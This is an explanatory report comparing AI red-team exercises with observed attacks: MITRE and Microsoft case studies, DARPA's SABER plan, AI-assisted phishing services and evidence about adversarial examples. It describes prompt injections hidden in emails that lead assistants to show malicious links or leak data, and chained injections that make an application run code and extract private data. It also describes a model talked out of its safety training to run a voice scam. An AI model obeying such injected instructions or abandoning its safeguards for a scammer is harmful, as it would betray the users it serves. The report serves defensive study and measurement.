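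- In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security got malicious emails past Proofpoint's commercial email protection after practising on a copy they had made of its model. A company could no longer assume that attackers can't study a filter they don't own. MITRE's entry mentions no test of whether recipients would have believed the emails.
- In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak its user's data. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything, so a phishing drill that counts clicks would have missed the attack entirely. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that attackers had used it.

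These cases are good starting points for scenarios because each involves an attack that once worked on a real product. They don't establish how often the attack works, how many other filters or assistants share the weakness, or whether an attacker would do better with a different method.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft has since published a much broader account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The company formally established its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both standalone models and applications built around a model.

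The team describes each operation with a threat model that has five parts:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the team is imitating.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack and the methods used at each stage, which the team matches to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

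Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who hides an instruction in a message. The weakness is that language models struggle to tell instructions from data, so the assistant may show the user a malicious link. The impact depends on what happens when the user clicks the link, which might steal data or install malware. Listing the impact separately keeps the team from treating the model's mistake as the end of the attack. The team also plans backwards from possible impacts, much as Google's planners begin with an attacker's aims.

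The actor the team simulates need not be hostile. In one case study the team played a distressed user seeking help from a chatbot, and in another an ordinary user of an image generator. The team has increasingly tested for harmful content as well as security flaws. Testing for accidental harm is valuable, but it is not adversary emulation. The figure of 80 operations includes both kinds of work, so it can't serve as the number of simulated attacks.

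#### Attacks without gradients

One of the eight lessons is that an attacker does not have to compute gradients to break an AI system. A gradient shows how the model's output would change if the attacker changed each part of the input slightly, so it points to the most effective changes. Computing one usually requires a lot of processing and full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. They cite a study of real attackers, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, in support.

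Their other reason is that the model is only one part of a product. In one operation, the team chained several hand-written prompt injections. The first gathered information about an application's internal functions, and later ones led the application to run code that extracted private user data. In another, the team found that an AI application for processing video relied on an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could have used the flaw to reach internal resources without attacking the model. The developers fixed it by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

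This is sensible advice for a team with limited time, but it is much weaker as a comparison between methods, because Microsoft doesn't report how often the team tried each kind of attack or how often each failed. A team that tries simple attacks first will tend to record more successes with them. Attackers may also still need systematic searches. In the edge exercise, an automated system kept altering the image, and the original account of the Azure exercise describes a methodical search for adversarial examples. An attacker who can query the model or a good enough replica can run such searches without gradients.

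#### An automated scam

The case study closest to AI-generated phishing tested whether a leading language model could run a scam by voice. The team used the model through its ordinary API and got it to accept the scammer's goal despite its safety training. The team then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that a person could talk to it naturally. The resulting demonstration worked, and it used some tools that anyone could get.

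Microsoft lists the impact as "User falls victim to a scam", but the case study does not describe a test in which anyone did. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the model or report how many conversations the team held, how often the model stayed in its role, or whether anyone found it convincing. The demonstration therefore shows that a scammer could assemble such a system, but not how many people it would deceive.

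The phishing experiments on staff and volunteers measured how people responded but stopped at a click or an entered password. A fuller test of voice scams could ask consenting participants to take calls over several weeks, some from the model and some from trained people following the same plan. It could record how many agreed to a harmless stand-in for a payment. The human callers are needed for comparison, because a high success rate for the model alone might only show that the plan was good.

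#### Discovery and measurement

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, so they would not consider the work a failure for lacking success rates. Red teaming takes more human effort than benchmarking, but it can reveal harms that no benchmark yet covers and risks specific to one product. A team that repeated every successful attack hundreds of times would have less time to find new ones.

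The two kinds of work are easier to combine than this suggests. The team's open-source tool, PyRIT, can run attacks automatically and repeat them to estimate how likely a failure is. To test the image generator for gender bias, the team submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. The published case study has four sample images but no totals. In this case at least, Microsoft could have published its counts without revealing anything about how to attack the product.

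### What exercises add and what the reports leave out

The main advantage of an exercise is that it can show whether an attacker could get access. A laboratory test may start by giving the attacker the training data and then measure what follows. In the Azure exercise, the team found that the data was readable because of a fault in the company's permissions, which testing the model alone would not have revealed.

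Exercises also include the software that acts on the model's answer. The Azure model's mistakes mattered because a portal automatically gave machines more work based on them. If the portal had prevented machines from being overloaded, the same adversarial examples would have fooled the model without disrupting anything. Conversely, an email assistant's small error may do serious harm if the assistant can read private files and open web pages.

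In principle, an exercise can also test the people who respond to an attack. A security desk might block the account after the first odd request, or might see the warning and assume that a machine is faulty. MITRE's summaries of the three early exercises and Microsoft's five case studies don't mention whether a defender noticed the attack in progress. According to the original case studies page, AI systems in production often have little or no logging, so defenders may have had nothing to notice, which would itself have been worth reporting.

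Omitting the number of attempts is just as serious. Suppose one team fools a company's fraud detector in an afternoon with its first idea, while a team testing another company's detector tries 40 ideas over six weeks and succeeds only with the last. Both teams could truthfully report that they studied the model, prepared adversarial examples and evaded detection. But the first company needs to act at once, while the second may already have a detector that is too much trouble for most criminals to evade, especially if its staff would have noticed the 39 failures.

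The cases also have no comparison groups. The Azure team already had a valid account on the portal, and someone with such an account might have been able to disrupt the service without studying the model. To find out what the adversarial examples added, Microsoft would have needed a second team with the same account and amount of time, but no methods for attacking models. The scam demonstration also had no human scammer to compare with the model.

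Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account could help attackers or embarrass a customer. But a few figures would reveal little about the method:

- the access the team started with and the access it gained
- the hours it spent and the number of approaches it tried
- how many approaches failed, and at what stage
- whether defenders noticed, and how soon
- what the same team achieved without attacking the model, if it tried

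Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE has argued that an AI red team should not sit within a government agency or company, partly because independence gives it a fresh perspective. Independence may also help a team choose harder targets or report unwelcome results, but it does not guarantee a fuller public report. In MITRE's own exercise, the team attacked another organisation's commercial service, and its summary is as short as Microsoft's.

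MITRE (2026) describes structured playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, with supporting code that lets users choose which model to test. If several organisations ran the same playbook and reported every attempt, their results would be comparable, which the existing case reports are not. The first scenarios target chatbots, so the playbooks would not yet allow such comparisons for mail filters or for phishing aimed at staff.

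### SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has planned exercises with repeated measurements under its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which opened to proposals in March 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have typically tested attacks on AI in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The risks to military systems in use therefore remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers in most demonstrations had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

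The Microsoft and MITRE exercises targeted commercial or internal systems, so they do not refute this premise. They suggest, however, that the gap between the laboratory and the field was narrower in business than in the military.

The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, set out its plan in slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). The plan is to combine four kinds of method: physical changes to the surroundings, adversarial AI, cyberattacks, and electronic warfare, which includes interference with radio signals and sensors. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with advanced methods and tools of all four kinds can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them.

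In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explained the combination by saying that testing has concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the environment, sensors, data or communication links. A drone's image model might perform perfectly in a laboratory and still fail because someone has corrupted the picture before it reaches the model.

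The SABER programme covers only attacks that affect the AI. This includes a conventional cyberattack if it gives access to an AI component and makes that component fail, but not a cyberattack that only uses AI as a tool. SABER could therefore include phishing as a way to gain access, but it would not test whether a language model writes better phishing messages. It also excludes generative models and concentrates on models that classify what sensors detect.

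The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and nine on a drone, with four experiments on each. The last two months are for documenting the lessons. The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed when driving itself and to stop the drone from completing its mission.

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness, R, by this formula:

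R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. R is meant to exceed its level in the first experiment by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

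Including time and cost corrects a weakness in ordinary case reports, which don't distinguish successful attacks that took a lot of time and money from those that took little. But it also makes R hard to interpret by itself. Suppose that an attack slows the vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 12, so P is 0.6, and that T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. If the team later halves the time and changes nothing else, R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20 per cent target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. DARPA would need to publish the three parts separately for readers to know what had improved.

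The slides also use P inconsistently. They define it by performance under attack, but for the drone they use the mission failure rate. A more damaging attack would then raise P and make the red team look less effective. The drone's success rate under attack would fit the formula better.

The hypothesis is about the difference between a team with the new tools and one without them, but the targets are based on the red team's own earlier results. By the fourth experiment, the team will have studied the same type of vehicle for months and might have improved even with its original tools. The public plan does not mention a separate team without the new tools. Adding one, with the same time and information about the vehicle, would test the hypothesis more directly.

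Other parts of the design are stronger. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the experiments will compare white-box, gray-box and black-box access, and a fourth level called "hidden-box", examine how stealthy the attacks are, and record the computing power that the red team uses. If the researchers change the access while keeping the target and the goal the same, they could learn how much each kind of inside knowledge helps an attacker, which can't be learned from the published exercises on commercial systems.

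DARPA expected to start the program in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. A notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the experiments on the ground vehicle would run until about March 2027.

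By early December 2026, no results from SABER's exercises were public. Some may never be, since participants need a security clearance and DARPA must review and approve any publication.

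## What real attackers have been seen doing

Most evidence about real attackers comes from companies that sell security products, and some comes from police and prosecutors. They have seen a great deal of phishing that involves AI but disagree about how much AI helps attackers. They have far less evidence of attackers using adversarial examples.

### Careless phishing

Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that AI had often made criminals' attacks weaker (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Her main example was a group Proofpoint calls TA4903, which specialises in phishing and in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted contact. The group used to impersonate US government bodies with sophisticated messages. Since it adopted AI tools, its emails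 often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have had no text. It now builds most of its phishing websites with AI coding tools, and the sites look so alike that people can recognise them more easily.

This compares the same group before and after it adopted AI, so a change in who was attacking doesn't explain the decline. But it is only one group, and Coker doesn't say how many messages were faulty or how many victims the group found. If AI let the group send ten times as many messages, it might earn more even if most of them were faulty. Sloppy phishing can also succeed. *Best of the Worst*, a report by IRONSCALES, another email security company, describes five attacks that worked despite mistakes the attackers should have caught, though it doesn't link those mistakes to AI.

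Larson also suggested that flawless spelling and grammar can make a message less believable, because real people make mistakes. The experiments on staff don't support this as a general rule, since generic messages written by models and by professionals got similar click rates.

She accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, but disputes that it automatically makes them more sophisticated. Proofpoint took the same view in *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published on 4 December.

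### Phishing without the usual warning signs

Six weeks earlier, Proofpoint had emphasised the opposite danger, arguing that AI is removing the awkward language and repeated templates that filters look for (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). In Proofpoint's example, one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each time from a different account, about a different property and in different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one, the invitation arrived 13 minutes after the first enquiry and linked to an unrelated website.

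A filter that relies on repeated wording or on a sender's past behaviour would have had little to detect. The campaign is weaker evidence of AI use, however, because the article infers that use from how quickly a model could do the work, and a person could write 30 short enquiries about houses in an afternoon.

The October argument also supports a kind of detection Proofpoint sells. On the day of Larson's talk, Proofpoint's *Europe's Threat Landscape in 2026* (2026) described criminals' campaigns as "increasingly sophisticated and localised". Five days later, Moore's *Every organization has to invest in getting this right* (2026) reported that the chief executive was warning of a new generation of threats. Larson's account is somewhat more credible because it fits this marketing less well. Even so, her conclusion that defence remains the same suits a company with established products.

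Both accounts can be true if some criminals use AI carelessly and others use it well. The emails that analysts have identified as AI-written are a poor guide to how many do each, because analysts often recognise AI use by careless mistakes. Suppose criminals send 1,000 AI-written messages, 100 of them careless, and analysts recognise AI in 90 per cent of the careless messages and 5 per cent of the rest. They will identify 90 careless messages and 45 careful ones, so two-thirds of the messages they identify will be careless, although only one in ten of all the AI-written messages is.

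### Phishing services with built-in AI

Some criminals rent phishing tools to others, and these services now include AI. One of them, EvilTokens, appeared in February 2026. According to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), customers paid $1,500 to start and $500 a month after that. They got 44 ready-made email themes and an AI assistant that helped with the messages. The assistant also read mailboxes the customer had already broken into and identified who in the company could move money.

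Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. In September it helped take down the service's infrastructure, and *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported two arrests. Microsoft sells security products too, but its figure is unusually useful because it counts break-ins and not just messages. We can't calculate a success rate from it without the number of messages sent, and it doesn't separate victims who received AI-written messages from those who received ready-made ones.

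Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) lists AI-assisted messages as one part of the EvilTokens service, alongside automated infrastructure and the theft of login tokens, which let a criminal into an account without its password. A drill that counts passwords typed into a fake page would not test staff against token theft.

In June, SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) attributed a 1,380% rise in attacks over the previous year largely to AI. The figure probably describes a wider category of phishing, because EvilTokens only appeared in February and had no attacks a year earlier. SC Media was summarising a news story about a report from Huntress, another security company, and its summary gives no evidence that AI caused the rise.

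In October, the email security company Abnormal AI described a second service, Athena StealthRoute. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company found about 89,700 messages linked to the service at around 2,280 organisations over six months. The service's "AI Studio" offers five kinds of writing task for phishing messages and related material, and a sixth that produces harmless-looking web pages to show to security scanners. An exercise that tested only employees would miss the sixth, which is aimed at software.

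Abnormal AI identified the messages by a pattern in their links. The total therefore measures use of the service, and some of those messages may have come from its marketplace of ready-made material. The total also leaves out organisations that Abnormal AI can't observe.

### Attacks that nobody counts

*Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that phishing detections by Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, rose to 4.5 times the previous year's level in Europe and 1.5 times worldwide. The increase could reflect more phishing, a better filter, or more customers. The count may also miss messages that fool both the filter and the reader.

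The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with nearly $900 million in losses, according to The Hacker News. These complaints cover more than phishing. The count also depends on victims noticing the crime, reporting it and recognizing whether AI was involved, so it can miss crimes that used AI and include some that didn't.

Neither kind of count shows what difference AI made. Measuring that would require comparing similar criminals with and without AI, as the experiments did with messages. The closest case is TA4903, whose messages got worse with AI.

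### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

For adversarial examples, the best-known study of real attackers is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Its co-author Hyrum Anderson also described Microsoft's Azure exercise. Laboratory attacks often compute gradients, but people from industry at a research seminar in July 2022 kept saying that real attackers guess. The idea for the paper came out of that seminar.

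Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to spot pages that imitated familiar brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them.

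Most of those pages differed from anything in the detector's training data. The team looked more closely at a small subset, and Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The techniques took little effort and were decades old. MITRE ATLAS includes the case as an incident, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, reports 147 instances of 11 kinds of change. Most were crude changes to a company's name or logo, such as a blurry image, and none of the changes required knowledge of the model.

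MITRE also notes in its record that other parts of the company's system caught the phishing sites, so the pages that got past one model did not necessarily reach victims. It is also unclear how many of the criminals were trying to fool a model. A blurry logo may just be a bad copy, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. In those cases, the detector made an ordinary error and the page is not an adversarial example.

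*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, tested whether such pages deceive people. A security company supplied hundreds of real phishing pages from late 2022 that had evaded its detector, most of them poorly made. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognised some of the pages, but others deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. This suggests that criminals can sometimes evade a detection model and deceive people without using any mathematics.

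#### Systems, costs and recommendations

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined Facebook's spam detector. It has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the top layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. The system's response combines several layers and is delayed, so attackers may not know which layer stopped them, or even that a model was involved. Many laboratory attackers, by contrast, get a score from the model after every attempt.

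The third case was the 2021 evasion competition. Of the three leading outside teams, the winner used the fewest queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on adversarial machine learning. CUJO AI, which ran the contest, had found in its own tests that a full score took a few days of intense effort, which query counts alone don't measure.

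The team then reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's time. From all this, Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Threat models should cover the whole system and state the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy precisely. Existing papers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently.
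- Researchers should count every cost, including human effort. Defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worthwhile, because such attackers are more common.
- Companies and academics should work together more, for example through payments for reporting flaws.
- Researchers should publish their code, which only half of the papers did, and treat errors as a chance to learn.

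#### How strong is the evidence?

The title goes further than the evidence. In a poster, the team concedes that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!", and calls for research into how investigators could recognise such attacks.

The sample of pages could easily have missed the best attacks, because the detector sent a page to the experts only when its confidence was neither high nor low. A very successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The sample is still good evidence that simple tricks confuse a commercial model.

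Later papers add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from Apruzzese and colleagues that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that such attacks are unlikely in practice because outsiders can't see inside these detectors or easily query them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers who never compute a gradient could still make random changes and keep whichever works best. Whether attackers search systematically and can see their results matters more to a defender than whether they use gradients. The phishing pages give no sign of such a search, but finished pages would seldom reveal one.

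### Fraud against face recognition

The largest sum linked to an attack on a model comes from a tax fraud in China. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million and calls the fraud an "adversarial attack" on the tax authority's face recognition. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports on the Shanghai prosecutors' case and gives the value of the fake tax invoices as US$76.2 million. The actual loss may have been much smaller, because a false invoice typically costs the state only the tax that someone avoids by using it.

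According to the copy of MITRE's record in PromptRiskDB, the group bought stolen identity details and photographs, and used ready-made tools to show the system fake video of the victims. They did not need to calculate an adversarial example. The model may have identified the face correctly and erred only in accepting that the person was there. The case is strong evidence that criminals will attack a model when it stands between them and a lot of money, but it provides little information about the methods covered in most research papers.

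A recent exercise resembles this crime. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that the red team of iProov, which sells identity checks, used widely available face-swapping tools to pass remote checks under a false identity. The technique was realistic, but the team worked in a test environment and did not have to make money from the false identity without getting caught.

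In December 2025, local government employees in Wenzhou, China, held up printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock them in for work, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). MITRE's 2020 exercise also fooled a face identification service with a printed pattern, but the team first designed the pattern on a substitute model, whereas the employees needed only pictures of their colleagues. A surveillance camera caught them, which shows that an ordinary defence can make up for a weak model.

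Other recent cases mostly involve the software around a model. In September 2025, Christina Liaghati of MITRE presented recent malicious attacks, some of which targeted the computers that host AI systems rather than the models. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The analysts looked for the techniques that attackers depend on most, which would be good places to block an attack. A red team that wants to follow current incidents therefore has more reason to test an agent's permissions than to alter images pixel by pixel.

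### How exercises differ from real attacks

Exercises vary, but they tend to differ from observed attacks in the following ways:

| | Exercises and experiments | Observed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Often a click, a password or a wrong answer from a model | Usually money, which takes several more steps |
| Access | Sometimes full knowledge of the model or guaranteed delivery of messages | Usually outsiders, but some have stolen accounts and personal data |
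| Effort | Days or weeks against one organisation | Months against thousands of organisations, with costs shared through services |
| Skill | Specialists in phishing or machine learning | Very mixed, with unskilled criminals renting skilled suppliers' tools |
| Defences | Sometimes one layer alone, or staff who expect a test | Every layer in use, but attackers can move on to a weaker target |

#### Where exercises are too strong

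Experts often write or correct the messages used in exercises, and they wouldn't send a blank email. If TA4903 is typical, a company tested with expert-written messages may do better against the real group than it did in the drill. Some experiments also gave the writer accurate personal details supplied by the participants, or made sure the spam filter let every message through.

White-box access is a greater advantage. The phishers in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues seem to have known nothing about the detector's internals, and neither the tax fraudsters nor the employees in Wenzhou needed to. An exercise that gives testers this access, or unlimited queries with a score after each one, skips the step that would stop most attackers.

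A red-team exercise also has to succeed against a particular organisation, whereas a criminal who fails at one company loses little by trying the next. EvilTokens' customers compromised an average of about 1.2 inboxes per organisation, which suggests that they spread their attacks across many organisations. A company may therefore be safe in practice from an attacker who could have broken in with more persistence.

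#### Where exercises are too weak

A criminal service that runs for seven months has more time to succeed than a two-week red-team exercise. If an organisation had a 5 per cent chance of a break-in every two weeks, its chance of at least one over 30 weeks would be about 54 per cent, assuming that each period was independent and its defences stayed the same. Unlike a red team with a deadline, attackers can also wait for a busy week or a new employee.

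Legal and ethical limits keep red teams from using some of the most useful resources available to attackers. The tax fraudsters bought stolen photographs, and EvilTokens' customers searched real mailboxes for people who handled payments. A red team limited to public information and synthetic accounts can't fully imitate either, so it may understate how convincing a message can be when the attacker has read the victim's correspondence.

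Many exercises also send each person only one message through one channel. The attacker in the estate agents' campaign opened with a harmless question about a house and sent the meeting link later, so a test that ended with the first reply would have missed the attack. Consenting staff could take part in a longer scenario with several messages or a call, but this takes more time, and callers must avoid collecting private information they don't need.

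A customer who couldn't build any part of EvilTokens could still use all of it, so a threat model for an "unskilled criminal" should include whatever that person can rent. The exercise would understate the threat if the red team imitated only the customer's own abilities, and overstate it if the team's experts fixed every mistake the customer would have made.

A drill with expert messages and no follow-up call may overstate how many people click and understate how much money a criminal could steal. These errors don't cancel out, so the exercise report should state each difference from real attacks separately instead of giving the exercise a single realism score.

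### Preparing for future attackers

Red teams can argue that their job includes attackers who do not yet exist. Defences take time to build, and an organisation that waits for the first confirmed attack may be its victim. Criminals may also improve quickly. TA4903 could correct its mismatched messages by checking them before sending, and EvilTokens reached more than 10,000 organisations within about seven months of first appearing.

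In their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote an argument that the expensive part of an attack with adversarial examples is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common pattern, not calculating an example. AI coding tools may also make that engineering much cheaper, and a single supplier could then rent the tool to many criminals, as EvilTokens did with phishing. The study's evidence dates from 2022, before criminals had today's models, so it is a weak basis for predicting that they will never use these methods.

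Money spent on defence against a possible attacker is not available for defence against present ones. If Larson is right that AI mainly helps attackers exploit weaknesses that defenders have long known about, a company should first fix any of those weaknesses it has left open. Speculative scenarios also have no natural limit, because planners can always imagine an attacker with enough knowledge and time to defeat any defence, and no incident can show that they assumed too much.

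Red teams have the strongest reason to prepare early for an attack when it is a small step beyond what criminals already do or when the possible loss is large. Criminals already rent AI tools, so using a current leading model to write phishing messages for a drill is a small step. A tax authority or bank that relies on face recognition has good reason to test it against better fakes than anyone has yet reported. But a small company whose filter already misses ordinary phishing would gain little from weeks of white-box attacks on that filter.

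A future scenario is also more useful if it depends on a condition someone can check later. For example, planners might assume that criminals can rent a tool that tests messages against a copy of the company's filter. Threat intelligence staff can then watch for such a tool, and if one appears, the company already knows how its filter performed. Until then, the result belongs in a separate part of the report from tests that imitate known attackers.

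## Measuring success against real adversaries

A success rate from a phishing drill or a laboratory measures only part of a real attack, under conditions that the tester chose. If one employee in ten clicks in a drill, a criminal's messages may not succeed at the same rate. The criminal may first have to get past a mail filter that the drill avoided, and gains nothing from a click until it leads to something they can use or sell.

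### From a message to a stolen account

When a phisher wants to take over an account, the sequence has six stages:

share of sent messages that succeed = delivered × opened × clicked × credentials given × access gained × not detected in time

Each factor is a conditional rate, the share of cases that pass one stage among those that passed the stage before. "Clicked", for example, is the share of people who followed the link among those who opened the message. In the illustration below, which uses invented rates, an attacker sends 10,000 messages through the company's filter, and a drill sends the same 10,000 with an exemption from the filter.

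| Stage | Conditional rate | Attack | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 20% (drill: 100%) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Opened | 60% | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Clicked | 15% | 180 | 900 |
| Credentials given | 50% | 90 | 450 |
| Access gained | 40% | 36 | 180 |
| Not detected in time | 50% | 18 | 90 |

The drill's manager would report a click rate of 9 per cent, which is 50 times the attacker's success rate of 0.18 per cent of messages sent. The lower figure should not reassure anyone, because the attacker would still hold 18 accounts.

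Researchers know much less about the later stages than about clicks. NCC Group, a security company, found that it captured about half as many credentials as clicks, although the share was only a third in some sectors, including health. The overall share is close to the 44 per cent in the lateral phishing experiment at a public university. How many stolen passwords give access depends on the company's other login checks, which few drills test. The stages also have to match the attack, because a criminal who steals login tokens, for example, doesn't need anyone to type a password.

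### What the filter would have stopped

Phishing drills often need an exemption from the email filter, because otherwise few messages might reach staff. The exemption distorts the measured success rate by an amount that varies widely. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of drills at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The hospital's security team exempted the drills from Office 365's filter, but in two of the months it set up the exemption wrongly for one group of staff, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. Ho and colleagues excluded the affected results, but the mistake suggests that the normal filter would have stopped most of the drill messages.

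In the experiment at Braunschweig, the exemption may have made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues report that when they ran their messages through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. The results from the two organisations show that no standard correction can turn a drill's click rate into a rate per message sent. They don't show which filter was better, because the messages also differed, although both organisations sent them through commercial training platforms.

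An exemption can also distort the click rate. Suppose half of the 10,000 messages in the illustration are crude and have a click rate of 4 per cent, while the other half are polished and have a rate of 14 per cent. The drill's overall rate is still 9 per cent. If the filter delivers 5 per cent of the crude messages and 35 per cent of the polished ones, 2,000 get through as before, but most of them are polished, so about 255 people click instead of the 180 expected at a 9 per cent rate. The drill would then overstate how many clicks the attacker gets and understate how often staff click on the messages that reach them.

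A red team can avoid much of this error by sending the same messages to test accounts behind the normal filter and recording which arrive. It can then calculate the staff's click rate separately for the messages the filter would have delivered.

Software can also inflate the number of clicks. Some security products visit the links in incoming mail to check them, and a wrong setting let Office 365 do this during some of the San Diego drills. Ho and colleagues therefore removed every click that came from Microsoft's network.

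### How precise a click rate is

A click rate from a small group is imprecise even for the one stage it measures. Heiding and colleagues' 2026 article on the experiment with paid volunteers gives click rates to one decimal place. For groups of about 25, each rate fits only one combination of group size and number of people who clicked. The table shows those counts, with two groups from Braunschweig for comparison.

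| Group | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Volunteers, human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Volunteers, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Volunteers, AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Braunschweig, personalised by a model | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Braunschweig, personalised by a person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

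In their 2024 paper, Heiding and colleagues give the sizes of the two AI groups the other way round, but the intervals would hardly change with 25 people in a group instead of 26.

If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small groups. With n people, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, the limits are:

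(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The experts and the automated system tied, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them runs from about 26 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 26 in the system's, so they may not have been equally good.

These intervals account only for chance variation. Volunteers who expect marketing emails may also behave differently from employees, and recruiting more such volunteers would not correct for that.

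### When one click is enough

An attacker who needs only one foothold cares less about the click rate than about the chance that anyone clicks. If each of n recipients clicks with probability p, and they decide independently, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Braunschweig, 3.9 per cent of recipients clicked on generic messages, and about 10 per cent clicked on messages personalised by a model. With five recipients, that difference raises the chance of at least one click from 18 to 41 per cent. With 50, it raises the chance only from 86 to over 99 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one click, the attacker would need 58 recipients at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one.

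The formula can mislead when recipients' decisions are linked. Suppose that in half of all campaigns the security desk removes the message before anyone reads it. Averaged over all campaigns, the two click rates would then be about 2 and 5 per cent. For 50 recipients, the formula gives chances of at least one click of 63 and 92 per cent. The true chances would be 43 and just under 50 per cent, because nobody can click in the campaigns that the desk stops. Similarly, the 18 accounts in the earlier illustration could be an average of campaigns in which the attacker keeps all 36 and campaigns in which the attacker loses them all after a single report.

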